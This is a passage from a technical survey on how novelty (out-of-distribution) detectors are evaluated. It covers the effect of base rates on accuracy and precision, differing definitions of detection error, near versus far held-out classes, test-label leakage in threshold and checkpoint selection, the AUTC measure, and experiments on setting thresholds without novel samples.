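Few published detectors come with guarantees like these. Researchers usually report how a detector did on a labelled test set, and the easiest figure to read is accuracy. If a share π of the test samples is novel, the detector is right about a share TPR of those and about a share 1 − FPR of the rest:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

The π in this formula comes from the test set, so a detector's accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on the mix of samples. If 1% of the samples are novel, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99%. On a balanced test set it gets 50%, as does a detector that flags everything, so balance prevents either useless detector from scoring well. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided the same problem by measuring AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve instead of accuracy.

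### What balance hides

Suppose detector C catches 95% of novel inputs and flags 20% of known ones, while detector D catches 60% and flags 1%. (These are new examples, unrelated to the bell curves of detectors A and B.)

| | Detector C | Detector D | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| FPR | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 87.5% | 79.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 1% novel | 80.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
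| Correct alarms in 10,000 inputs, 1% novel | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms in 10,000 inputs, 1% novel | 1,980 | 99 | 0 |
| Precision, 1% novel | 4.6% | 37.7% | – |

C's accuracy on the balanced test set is eight points higher than D's. At a base rate of 1%, a ranger using C opens 2,075 flagged photographs to find 95 novel animals, while a ranger using D opens 159 to find 60. Measuring accuracy at the true base rate would not show which detector to use either, because a detector that never flags anything then has the highest accuracy. C is more accurate than D only if more than 35% of the inputs are novel.

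Which detector is better depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, C finds 35 more novel animals than D in 10,000 photographs and raises 1,881 more false alarms, or about 54 for each extra find. C is the better choice there if a miss is worse than 54 false alarms. On the balanced test set, C raises only about half an extra false alarm per extra find, which is why it looks so good there. Balanced accuracy, which rises and falls with Youden's J, always compares the detectors using that second ratio, whatever the base rate.

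### Detection error with equal class probabilities

Many papers report the detection error, which is one minus accuracy, and weight the two classes equally in its formula. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known images, and defined the detection error as half the share of known images it flags plus half the share of novel images it misses. The first term is always 2.5%, so their detection error equals half of FPR95 (with known as the positive class) plus 2.5 percentage points, and it adds no information to FPR95.

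*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) defines its setting so that each test input is equally likely to be known or novel. Lee and colleagues' version of the measure, described earlier, takes the highest accuracy over all thresholds instead of fixing one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that both versions are used under the same name.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, from 2026, reports detection error at the best threshold. It tests an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using house-number images from the SVHN dataset as the novel samples. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detector also accepts 30.5% of the novel ones. The paper reports a detection error of 8.8%, while the formula of Liang and colleagues would give 17.8% for the same detector,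 so comparisons of detection error across papers can be off by a factor of two.

The equal weights also matter at a fixed threshold. At the one that accepts 95% of known images, this detector is wrong about 5% of known and 30.5% of novel images:

| Mix of inputs | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Full test sets: 10,000 known, 26,032 novel | 23.4% |
| Equal class probabilities | 17.8% |
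| 1% novel | 5.3% |

Equal weighting lets researchers compare results from test sets of different sizes, and it prevents a detector from scoring well by never flagging anything. But a detection error of 17.8% does not predict how often the detector will be wrong in use. At a base rate of 1%, it is wrong 5.3% of the time, about five times as often as a detector that never flags anything.

### The proportions of current benchmarks

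Few large benchmarks are balanced. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the main benchmarks for image classifiers, with results for nearly 40 methods. Its largest test compares 45,000 known images, from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with one novel dataset at a time. An earlier version, *OpenOOD* (2022), compared 10,000 known CIFAR images with 36,500 novel photographs of places. Benchmarks for anomaly detection in tables of measurements tend to have fewer anomalies than normal samples. *D2H-AD* (Ghajari, Ghajari and colleagues, 2026) uses five such datasets, including one of lymph-node examinations with six anomalies.

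| Known samples | Novel samples | Novel share | Accuracy of a detector that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10,000) | Places365 (36,500) | 78% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 (10,000) | SVHN (26,032) | 72% | 28% |
| ImageNet (45,000) | SSB-hard (49,000) | 52% | 48% |
| ImageNet (45,000) | NINCO (5,879) | 12% | 88% |
| Lymph-node records (142) | Anomalous records (6) | 4% | 96% |

As with the test sets in the first section, none of these shares estimates a base rate.

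Accuracy, precision and F1 change with the share of novel samples in the test set, but TPR, FPR and measures built only from them, such as AUC, FPR95, balanced accuracy and the equal-probability detection error, do not. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which Zhang and colleagues report alongside AUC and FPR95, also changes with this share. The curve plots precision against TPR over all thresholds. A detector whose score is unrelated to novelty has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of novel samples, so this share is the baseline for AUPR.

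Hendrycks and Gimpel printed this floor next to every AUPR, which makes the effect easy to see in their results. Three of their tests have the same AUC:

| Known and novel samples | Novel share | AUC | AUPR, novel as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of scenes | 67% | 95% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| News stories on 40 known and 12 held-out subjects | 7% | 95% | 60% |

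The three tests use different classifiers, so the class ratio may not explain the whole gap. But AUPR falls similarly for a single detector as novel samples become rarer. Detector A, with an AUC of 92%, has an AUPR of about 92% on a balanced test set, 69% at the proportions of the NINCO test and 27% at a base rate of 1%. AUPR therefore indicates how well a detector would perform on a stream only if the test set has the stream's proportions.

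### How the held-out classes change the result

Rebalancing a test set is easier than choosing which classes to hold out. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then tested it on other text. The AUC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Researchers call novel samples near if they resemble the known ones and far if they don't. In *OpenOOD*, near datasets differ from the known classes only in what the images show, while far datasets also differ in the kind of image. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, other small photographs of objects are near, and digits, textures and scenes are far. Perera and Patel, in *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, give the example of a dog breed classifier, for which an unseen breed is harder to detect as novel than a picture without a dog.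 They also trained a network on 128 object classes, including calculators, and showed it a picture of playing cards, which were not among those classes. The picture activated many of the network's calculator features and got a high score for "calculator".

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7 so that images of the same digit ended up close together. House numbers, object photographs and random noise landed well away from the three clusters, but the unseen digits 5, 9 and 1 landed too close. A test with only the more distant kinds of images would have missed this weakness.

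The grouping is partly a matter of convention. With 1,000 varied classes in ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which novel classes were similar, so they grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them, which makes near datasets harder by construction. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead uses CLIP to measure distances between datasets and sorts them into near, mid and far. By this measure, house numbers are at mid distance from CIFAR but far from TinyImageNet, a set of 200 object classes.

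The best detector also changed with the distance. In convolutional networks, an older design for image classifiers, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the feature vectors became more competitive as the distance grew. In fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer design, other kinds of score did best. A detector that does best on a far test set may therefore be the wrong choice for a camera trap that will photograph a new antelope species.

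### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the detection methods have a more basic problem than the choice of test set. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell the known classes apart. Distance scores then measure whether an input's feature vector is unusual, and softmax scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither measures whether the input's class was absent from training.

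In one demonstration, a network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs held out, so nothing in training required it to learn how a dog differs from a cat. A distance score that allows for the spread of the known feature vectors got an AUC of 0.537. If the scores of known and novel samples followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy at that AUC would be about 53%.

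Larger models did better but had the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accept 95% of known images. Scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed more than 60% of novel images on average, which puts balanced accuracy below 68%. With a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores accepted more than 95% of the novel sentence pairs from one collection and more than 92% from another, compared with 95% for a random score.

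To find out how much of the error a better score could remove, one study trained a simple classifier on the feature vectors of both known and novel images, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets, and for the largest model tested it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC. The study also found that the feature directions that best separate one novel dataset from the known images make detection worse on others.

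I find the argument convincing about what the scores measure, but less so as a verdict on the whole method.

The scores still separate many novel classes well, as the AUCs of 95% above show, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. The argument does not apply to methods such as AdaDetect, which learn from unlabelled inputs in the stream and so see actual novel samples. For the detectors it covers, balanced accuracy measures performance on one pairing of known and held-out classes, and can drop to chance on another.

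### Scenes, overlaps and splits

Feeney and colleagues' warning about single-object test images applies to the known classes too. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these photographs, even though they come from the known distribution. The AUC for distinguishing them from novel images was only about 0.6. A test set of single-object pictures would therefore understate the false alarms from cluttered scenes.

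Overlap between the classes has the opposite effect and makes a detector look worse. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet, about 12% of the set, because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and 1,305 from the photographs of places. If a share q of the "novel" samples actually belongs to known classes, the measured TPR is

(1 − q) × TPR + q × FPR

With q = 12%, detector C's measured TPR falls from 95% to 86%, and its balanced accuracy from 87.5% to 83%. The detector has not changed, but when it correctly accepts a known image that is mislabeled as novel, the test counts a miss.

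When the known and held-out classes are chosen at random, the result depends partly on luck. There are 210 ways to divide the ten handwritten digits into six known and four held-out classes, and a split that holds out 9 but trains on 4 is likely to be harder than one that holds out both. Averaging over several splits reduces the effect of luck, but the average may not match the result on any of them. The part-of-speech model's two AUCs average about 70%, which is lower than its AUC on tweets and higher than its AUC on weblogs. Someone who does not know what kind of novelty to expect learns more from the worst result than from the mean.

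### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

A reported accuracy needs a threshold. If a researcher tries every threshold on the labelled test set and reports the best accuracy, the labels have helped to produce the result. Even a score unrelated to novelty then appears to work. With n known and n novel samples, its expected best accuracy is

1/2 + (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (4n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of orders in which the two classes can appear in the ranking.

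| Balanced test set | Expected best accuracy of a useless detector |
|---|---|
| 20 samples | 62% |
| 200 samples | 54% |
| 2,000 samples | 51% |

Larger test sets shrink this effect, but they do not help if the researcher picks a new threshold for each novel dataset. Suppose known scores follow N(0, 1), scores from a near dataset follow N(2, 1) and scores from a far one follow N(4, 1). The best thresholds for the near and far datasets are 1 and 2, with false positive rates of 15.9% and 2.3%. The balanced accuracies are 84.1% and 97.7%, but no single threshold gives both.

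In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured a closely related leak in a benchmark for detectors of anomalous graphs, such as unusual molecules, that train only on normal graphs. The benchmark reports AUC, which needs no threshold, but its code used the test labels to pick the checkpoint (saved model state) with the best test AUC. Compared with using the final state, this raised the average AUC of 12 detectors on nine datasets by 5.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.97 to 6.24.

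They then chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured AUC on the other half. About half of the gain disappeared, so that part came from selecting and reporting on the same graphs. The rest carried over to new graphs, but a user could get it only with labelled anomalies, which are not available in this setting. Eight of the 14 other code bases they examined also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. The two best detectors stayed ahead under every selection rule, but the order of the others changed.

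A detector's threshold can also be set from the base rate. Ghajari and colleagues compared their method with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that flags a preset share of the samples. They set that share to the true proportion of anomalies in each dataset, which nobody would know in use. They nevertheless write that they used no test-set information to choose the settings.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on known data or on a separate set of novel samples, and using it unchanged on every test dataset. OpenOOD v1.5 includes suitable data. To tune the detectors' settings, Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 known ImageNet images and 1,763 novel ones whose classes do not appear in the test. Other researchers have used stand-ins for novel samples, such as the misclassified known images in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in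 Neural Networks* (2018).

### AUTC and the gap between the classes

Even an honestly chosen threshold can be fragile if known and novel scores lie close together. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that penalizes this, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the FPR and the share of novel inputs missed, each plotted against the threshold. A perfect detector that gives every known input 0 and every novel input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has 0.5.

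Their example compares two imaginary models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Known inputs flagged when 95% of novel ones are caught | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 20.9% | 27.1% |

The usual measures favour model 2. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would rather deploy model 1, because its scores are further apart, so a small error in the threshold changes fewer decisions. In another of their examples, two models both have an AUC of 100% but AUTCs of 5.2% and 42.7%.

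The areas have a simple meaning. A known input with a score of 0.2 is a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.2, so it adds 0.2 to the first area. A novel input with a score of 0.7 is a miss at every threshold above 0.7 and adds 0.3 to the second. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

AUTC = (1 − (mean novel score − mean known score)) / 2

So AUTC depends only on the distance between the two average scores, which is 0.58 for model 1 and 0.46 for model 2. Two detectors that each average 0.4 on known inputs and 0.6 on novel inputs both have an AUTC of 40%, even if one gives every known input exactly 0.4 and every novel input exactly 0.6, while the other's known and novel scores overlap heavily.

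AUTC also depends on the scale of the score, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The AUTC for the 20 photographs in the first section is 35%. The score used there cannot exceed two thirds with three classes, and dividing every score by two thirds lowers the AUTC to 28% without changing the ranking or any decision.

They also warn that AUTC may not suit scores meant as probabilities, and a low base rate makes this problem worse. If detector A reports calibrated probabilities for a balanced stream, its AUTC is about 22%. If it reports them for a stream with 1% novel inputs, it ranks the inputs the same way, but even most novel inputs get low probabilities, and the AUTC rises to about 42%, close to that of a random score.

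AUTC, like balanced accuracy, gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest reporting the areas for the two types of error separately or weighting them by severity. They also recommend reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC. An engineer with a known tolerance for false alarms can check fragility more directly by moving the threshold slightly in each direction and seeing how much the FPR and TPR change.

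## Experiments on setting the threshold without the novel class in hand

An engineer has to set the threshold before the first novel input arrives, so the tuning relies on a substitute, such as images from an unrelated dataset, known classes treated as novel, or known samples alone. Several research groups have tuned detectors on such substitutes and then tested them on a type of novelty not used in the tuning.

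### One novel dataset for tuning, another for testing

Early tests of novelty detectors were lenient because researchers picked the threshold using images from one novel dataset, then measured accuracy on more images from the same dataset. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) instead measured accuracy on a different novel dataset. For example, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the known data, they might set the threshold using handwritten digits and test the detector on pictures of clothing.

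The experiments used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, which gave 46 pairs of datasets for the old test and 308 triplets for the new one. Known and novel samples were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. One method, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the known images from the tuning images, was nearly perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68% when the novel images came from a third. If it still accepted almost every known image, as seems likely, it caught only about 36% of those novel images.

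In general, methods with more adjustable parts lost more accuracy on the third dataset. A threshold on a single score leaves less room for overfitting, but none of the methods did well. Even the best, ODIN, averaged below 80% accuracy. This detector, by Liang, Li and Srikant, slightly perturbs each image and rescales the logits before taking the top softmax probability. Comparing raw pixels with the nearest training image beat a plain softmax threshold on average, although its accuracy was close to chance on larger and more varied images.

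These networks are old, and the novel samples came from other datasets instead of held-out classes from the same source, so the accuracies are of little use for judging current detectors. Shafaei and colleagues also advised engineers to tune on the widest variety of anomalies they can find. They did not test this advice, because they tuned on a single novel dataset in each run.

### Four ways to build the tuning set

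Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested thresholds set without the novel class in hand. Their detectors look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a positive is a misclassified input, whether or not its class is new. They combined three datasets of known classes, two networks and four scores into 24 detectors, and tested each against nine threats. Three were datasets of novel classes, three were distortions such as blur, and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail.

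For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- known data only
- known data and the target threat, meaning the one used in the test
- known data and the eight other threats
- known data and all nine threats

The test always used fresh known images and fresh images of the target threat.

The first experiments used the threshold that maximized F1. In 116 of the 864 runs, this threshold flagged every test input because of the mix of positives and negatives in the tuning set. If 80% of the tuning samples are positive, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.889, while a good detector that catches 80% of positives and flags 5% of negatives gets only 0.883. With equal class sizes, flagging everything gives 0.667 and the good detector gets 0.865.

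Dang and colleagues tried two fixes: repeating samples of the rarer class until the classes were closer in size, and maximizing G-mean, which is zero for a detector that flags everything. Thresholds set using F1 with repeated samples caught more errors, while those set using G-mean raised fewer false alarms.

Tuning with the target threat gave the best results whether F1 or G-mean set the threshold. Once the tuning set included the eight other threats, however, adding the target threat made no significant difference, because it had too few samples to move the threshold much. In the realistic case, where the target threat is unknown, adding the other threats helped when F1 set the threshold and hurt when G-mean did. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. Known data alone with G-mean gave higher G-mean scores in the test than known data plus other threats with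 F1, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly. They therefore recommend tuning on known data alone, with G-mean, when the threat is unknown.

Their statistical tests rank the four tuning sets across 216 cases but do not show how large the differences are. One case gives an idea of the size. They picked it because the tuning sets differed most there, so it is close to the upper end. The known data were CIFAR-10 images, the threat was an adversarial attack, and G-mean set the threshold:

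| Tuning set | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known data only | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| Known data and target threat | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.791 |
| Known data and other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.719 |

The other threats raised the threshold because they included many odd-looking images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Tuning the threshold to avoid flagging those images led to more misses.

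All three thresholds lie on the same ROC curve, so whether the third is worse depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from the first threshold to the third lowers the detection rate by 29.6 points and the false alarm rate by 16.2 points. If 1% of inputs were errors, the third threshold would avoid 54 false alarms for each extra miss, which many users would accept.

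The usual rule of accepting 95% of correctly classified known inputs did worse than G-mean tuning on both balanced measures, F1 and G-mean. But for detector A, the 95% rule is better when novelty is rare. At a base rate of 1%, if a miss counts as 20 false alarms, its errors are equivalent to about 1,220 false alarms per 10,000 inputs, compared with 1,890 for the G-mean threshold.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about novel classes. First, six of the nine threats were not novel classes, and Dang and colleagues leave open whether the families of threats behave differently. Second, their known data includes positives, the images that the classifier gets wrong, so they can calculate a G-mean from known data alone. A detector of novel classes has no positives in its known data unless an engineer treats those mistakes as stand-ins for novel samples.

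### Misclassified known samples as stand-ins

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, from 2018, made that substitution. The paper's detector has a second output, a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training replaces the network's predicted probabilities p with c × p + (1 − c) × y, where y is the correct answer, so a low c gives the network a hint. It also adds a penalty of −log c to the loss. To keep the total loss low, the network has to lower c only on images it would otherwise get wrong. After training, a low c marks an input as novel.

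The paper compared two ways to set the threshold, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and a mixture of five sets of scene and object photographs as the novel data. The first way used real novel images. The second used known images that the classifier had mislabelled. The table gives the detection error:

| Network | Softmax score, tuned on novel images | Softmax score, tuned on mistakes | Learned confidence, tuned on novel images | Learned confidence, tuned on mistakes |
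|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Setting the threshold with stand-ins instead of real novel images worsened results by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, a small loss compared with those in the three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues. The loss was larger for the learned confidence than for the softmax score. On DenseNet this reversed their ranking, with the learned confidence better on real novel images but worse on stand-ins.

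In every test, the threshold set with the stand-ins flagged more inputs than the best threshold for real novel images. The paper counts this as an advantage because it makes the detector more cautious. But a user who rarely sees a novel input would get more false alarms, and the equally weighted detection error understates this drawback.

The method also needs a classifier that makes enough mistakes, since the misclassified images stand in for novel ones. The networks with learned confidence misclassified 3.5% to 5.4% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 350 to 540. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy would misclassify only ten. The novel images in this test were also mostly unlike the known ones, so the test does not show how well the stand-ins work for a novel class that resembles a known one, such as a new species of antelope.

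### Treating each known class as novel in turn

Experiments that hold out known classes come closer to setting the threshold without the novel class. In *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023) removed each known class in turn, trained a model on the rest, found the best threshold for detecting the removed class, and averaged these thresholds.

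Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez applied the method to a system that learns new classes one at a time. The system measures how similar an input is to each known class and flags the input as novel if its similarity to the best-matching class is more than η standard deviations below that class's average. The original system fixed η at 1. After each new class arrived, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez worked out which η would have been best for it and averaged that value into the threshold. For comparison, they computed a look-ahead threshold, chosen with access to the next novel class.

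Each experiment started with five known classes out of ten, and they repeated it with ten random seeds. Their main text states that the averaged threshold closely matched the look-ahead one. The appendix is less favourable. On the MNIST digits, the two thresholds caught these shares of the novel class:

| Known classes | Look-ahead, tuned for total accuracy | Averaged, tuned for total accuracy | Look-ahead, tuned for G-mean | Averaged, tuned for G-mean |
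|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 81% | 94% | 91% |
| 6 | 60% | 46% | 86% | 68% |
| 7 | 44% | 22% | 66% | 39% |
| 8 | 30% | 25% | 64% | 44% |
| 9 | 32% | 26% | 67% | 63% |

With seven known classes, the averaged threshold detected half as many novel digits as the look-ahead threshold when both were set to maximize total accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on known and novel classes. The claim that the two thresholds perform similarly is based on total accuracy in the G-mean runs, where the gap on MNIST was between 0.5 and 6.3 points. In those runs, at seven known classes, the averaged threshold missed many more novel digits but recognized 74% of known ones, against 58% for look-ahead, so averaging the known and novel accuracies hid most of the difference.

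In the total-accuracy runs with seven known classes, the average η was almost the same for both methods, 1.99 and 2.17. The averaged method probably did worse because the best threshold differs between unseen digits, so a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for each of them. The results also varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 18 and 24 points for the 22% and 44%.

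On CIFAR-10 with five known classes, the averaged threshold erred in the opposite direction. It caught 86% of novel images, compared with 62% for the look-ahead threshold, but its accuracy on known images was 30%, compared with 47%. With six or more known classes, the system recognized less than 20% of known images under any threshold, so we can learn little about thresholds from those runs.

The method still improves greatly on the fixed rule in some settings. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) with nine known classes, the fixed rule, η = 1, detected 0.1% of novel images, the averaged threshold 50% and the look-ahead threshold 69%. On MNIST with five known classes, however, the fixed rule had a higher total accuracy than either alternative in the runs tuned for that measure, so the look-ahead threshold is not a strict upper limit.

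### A 2026 version for current detectors

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the held-out-class idea to a detector's internal settings, such as the value at which it clips unusually large features before calculating the score. They first showed that the ranking of leading detectors on OpenOOD changes with the novel dataset used for tuning.

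Their alternative needs only the training data. For CIFAR-10, they held out one to five of the ten classes at random, with ten random choices for each number, and trained a new network for each of the 50 splits. They then searched for the settings with the highest average AUC at separating held-out from remaining classes, using balanced samples. They compared this with tuning on images of random noise and on known images with small adversarial changes. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, averaged over its six novel test datasets:

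| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered known images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| ASH | 1 | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| VRA | 3 | 74.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% |

KNN scores a sample by its nearest-neighbour distance, while the others reshape the features before scoring. As in the 2018 results, detectors with more settings depend more on the tuning data, but even a single setting can matter. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known data and one of the two networks, KNN's AUC on the iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals was 64% after tuning on noise and 86% after tuning on held-out classes.

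Mondal and colleagues expected tuning on held-out classes to prepare a detector for both near and far novelty, because these classes are hard examples that lie close to the known data. Their comparison with OpenOOD's tuning images only partly supports this. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on held-out classes gave a slightly higher AUC for near novelty in eight of ten comparisons, but a lower AUC for far novelty in all ten, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. OpenOOD's tuning images have an advantage for far novelty because they come from the same photo collection as one of the far test sets.

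Mondal and colleagues judge the two approaches generally comparable, which is fair for AUC. They did not study the final threshold that an engineer would still have to set. The 2023 results suggest that this step is more fragile, because AUC does not measure whether a threshold that suits one held-out class suits the next.

### Thresholds from known samples alone

The quantile rule requires no substitute, because it fixes the false alarm rate without optimizing detection. Experiments then need to measure how many novel inputs the threshold catches.

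In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) used an array of gas sensors to sample the air around acorn seedlings infected with one of five root pathogens, or around uninfected material. They scored each sample by its distance to the nearest known class in a late layer of a small neural network. They withheld each pathogen in turn and set the threshold by the quantile rule.

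At a false alarm rate of about 5%, this threshold caught 87.3% of readings from the withheld pathogen. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that flags a reading only if a second, separately trained detector agrees. The false alarm rate fell to 0.8% and the detection rate to 66.8%. Two independent tests at 5% each would both raise a false alarm on only 0.25% of readings, so the two detectors tended to raise false alarms on the same readings. The stricter rule would still be far more precise when novel readings are rare, with 46% of its alarms correct at a base rate of 1%, against 15% for the single test.

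The stricter rule prevented the system from creating a class for the new pathogen in six of 25 simulated runs. The system created a new class only after both tests had flagged 20 readings, which did not happen in those runs.

These results come from 15 jars per class, each measured about 22 times in quick succession, and the data file does not record which reading came from which jar. Siwek and colleagues kept neighbouring readings together when they split the data, but they could not rule out that the same culture appeared on both sides of the split. The detection rate may therefore be too high.

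Their second experiment used a public set of 13,910 gas measurements, recorded over 36 months while the sensors slowly drifted. They tested each of ten batches after training on the other nine. The distance score had an AUC of 0.628, compared with 0.971 on the acorns. Averaging two classifiers' probabilities gave a higher AUC of 0.768, although it had done slightly worse than the distance score on the acorns. With so few pathogens and gases, none of these differences between scores is statistically significant. The AUC of the averaged probabilities varied more with the gas withheld (0.36 to 0.90) than with the batch tested (0.64 to 0.89).

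Mittag and colleagues set every alarm threshold on fault-free flights of their simulated spacecraft, and they also found that performance depended on the kind of novelty. The best detector for noisy sensors had an AUC of 0.999. For sensor readings that arrived late, the best AUC was 0.697. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few moments earlier. For a fault that distorted the craft's movement only while the main engine fired, the best AUC was 0.636. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would limit balanced accuracy to about 60% at any threshold.

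*DetectViT* (2026) may be a counterexample, though from a related task. It detects images that carry a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker has taught the model to respond to. It sets its thresholds three standard deviations from the mean score on as few as 64 or 128 clean images, which need not resemble the training data. Detection was strong with clean images from all seven sources, including photographs of food, pets and flowers.

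This works because clean images get similar scores whatever they show. A novelty score should change with the content of the image, so photographs of food would be novel to a classifier of African animals and could not stand in for images of known classes. The three-sigma rule also assumes normally distributed scores, which the paper checked for its own method. Even with such scores, a one-sided threshold set from 64 samples would give a false alarm rate anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.8%.

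### NovelCraft's two regimes

The best detector can also depend on which error a user most wants to avoid. Feeney and colleagues tested five detectors on scenes from a modified version of the video game Minecraft, in which a software agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. The novel images showed objects that never appeared in training, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT. The researchers had five novel object types for tuning the detectors and 44 others for testing them.

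The experiments compared the detectors at two threshold settings, one that catches 95% of novel images and one at which 80% of alarms are correct.

| Detector | AUC | Known images flagged at 95% detection | Novel images caught at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 74.5% | 90.7% | 2.6% |
| ODIN | 70.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 68.9% | 78.0% | 2.7% |
| One-class SVM | 58.4% | 90.3% | 0% |
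| Deep Ensemble | 55.4% | 100% | 2.9% |

NDCC, a classifier trained to group each known class tightly, has the highest AUC but is not the best in either regime. The autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct known images and flags those it reconstructs badly, is best when misses matter most. The Deep Ensemble, which averages five classifiers, has the lowest AUC but the highest detection rate at 80% precision. It also has the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 62% compared with 48% for NDCC.

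That last figure may be an artefact. At 95% detection the Deep Ensemble flags every known image, which suggests that it gives many images the same score. If so, its precision-recall curve has few points, and software that joins them with straight lines overstates the area under the curve. The area under a single line from the ensemble's 80%-precision operating point to the point where it flags everything would alone be about 58%.

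Whether a threshold meets the 80% precision target depends on the base rate of novel images, which is much higher in the test set than in a typical novel episode. After the removal of images in which the unusual object is barely visible, the test set has 890 normal and 3,530 novel images, so a detector that flagged every image would have 79.9% precision. Feeney and colleagues therefore weighted the results as if 75% of images were normal and 25% novel, because about a quarter of the frames in a typical novel episode show the new object. The published precisions at 95% detection match this weighting.

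At a base rate of 25%, a precision of 80% requires a TPR 12 times as high as the FPR. At a base rate of 1%, the same ratio would give a precision of 11%. None of the five detectors comes close to this ratio at a useful detection rate, which is why the last column of the table is so low. The comparison in that column also depends on very few known images. At their thresholds, NDCC and the Deep Ensemble each flag one of the 890 normal images, and the autoencoder flags two. With one false alarm in 890, the true FPR could be as high as 0.53%, which would lower the Deep Ensemble's precision to 64%. The top three detectors differ by about 11 of the 3,530 novel images, so their order in that column is uncertain.

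Both regimes use thresholds read from the test results, since the published precisions imply a detection rate of exactly 95% on the test images. The experiment therefore shows how the regime affects the ranking, but not whether a threshold tuned on the five available novel objects would work for the other 44.

A second experiment in the same paper tested detection on whole episodes instead of single images and required a precision of 95%. The published figures imply that about 85% of the episodes were novel, so the TPR needed to be only 3.3 times the FPR. The best detector, which combined images with a text description of the game world, caught 75% of novel episodes at that precision and raised its first alarm after 13 frames on average. At a threshold that caught 95% of novel episodes, the average delay was 7 frames.

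## Experiments that change the share of novel samples

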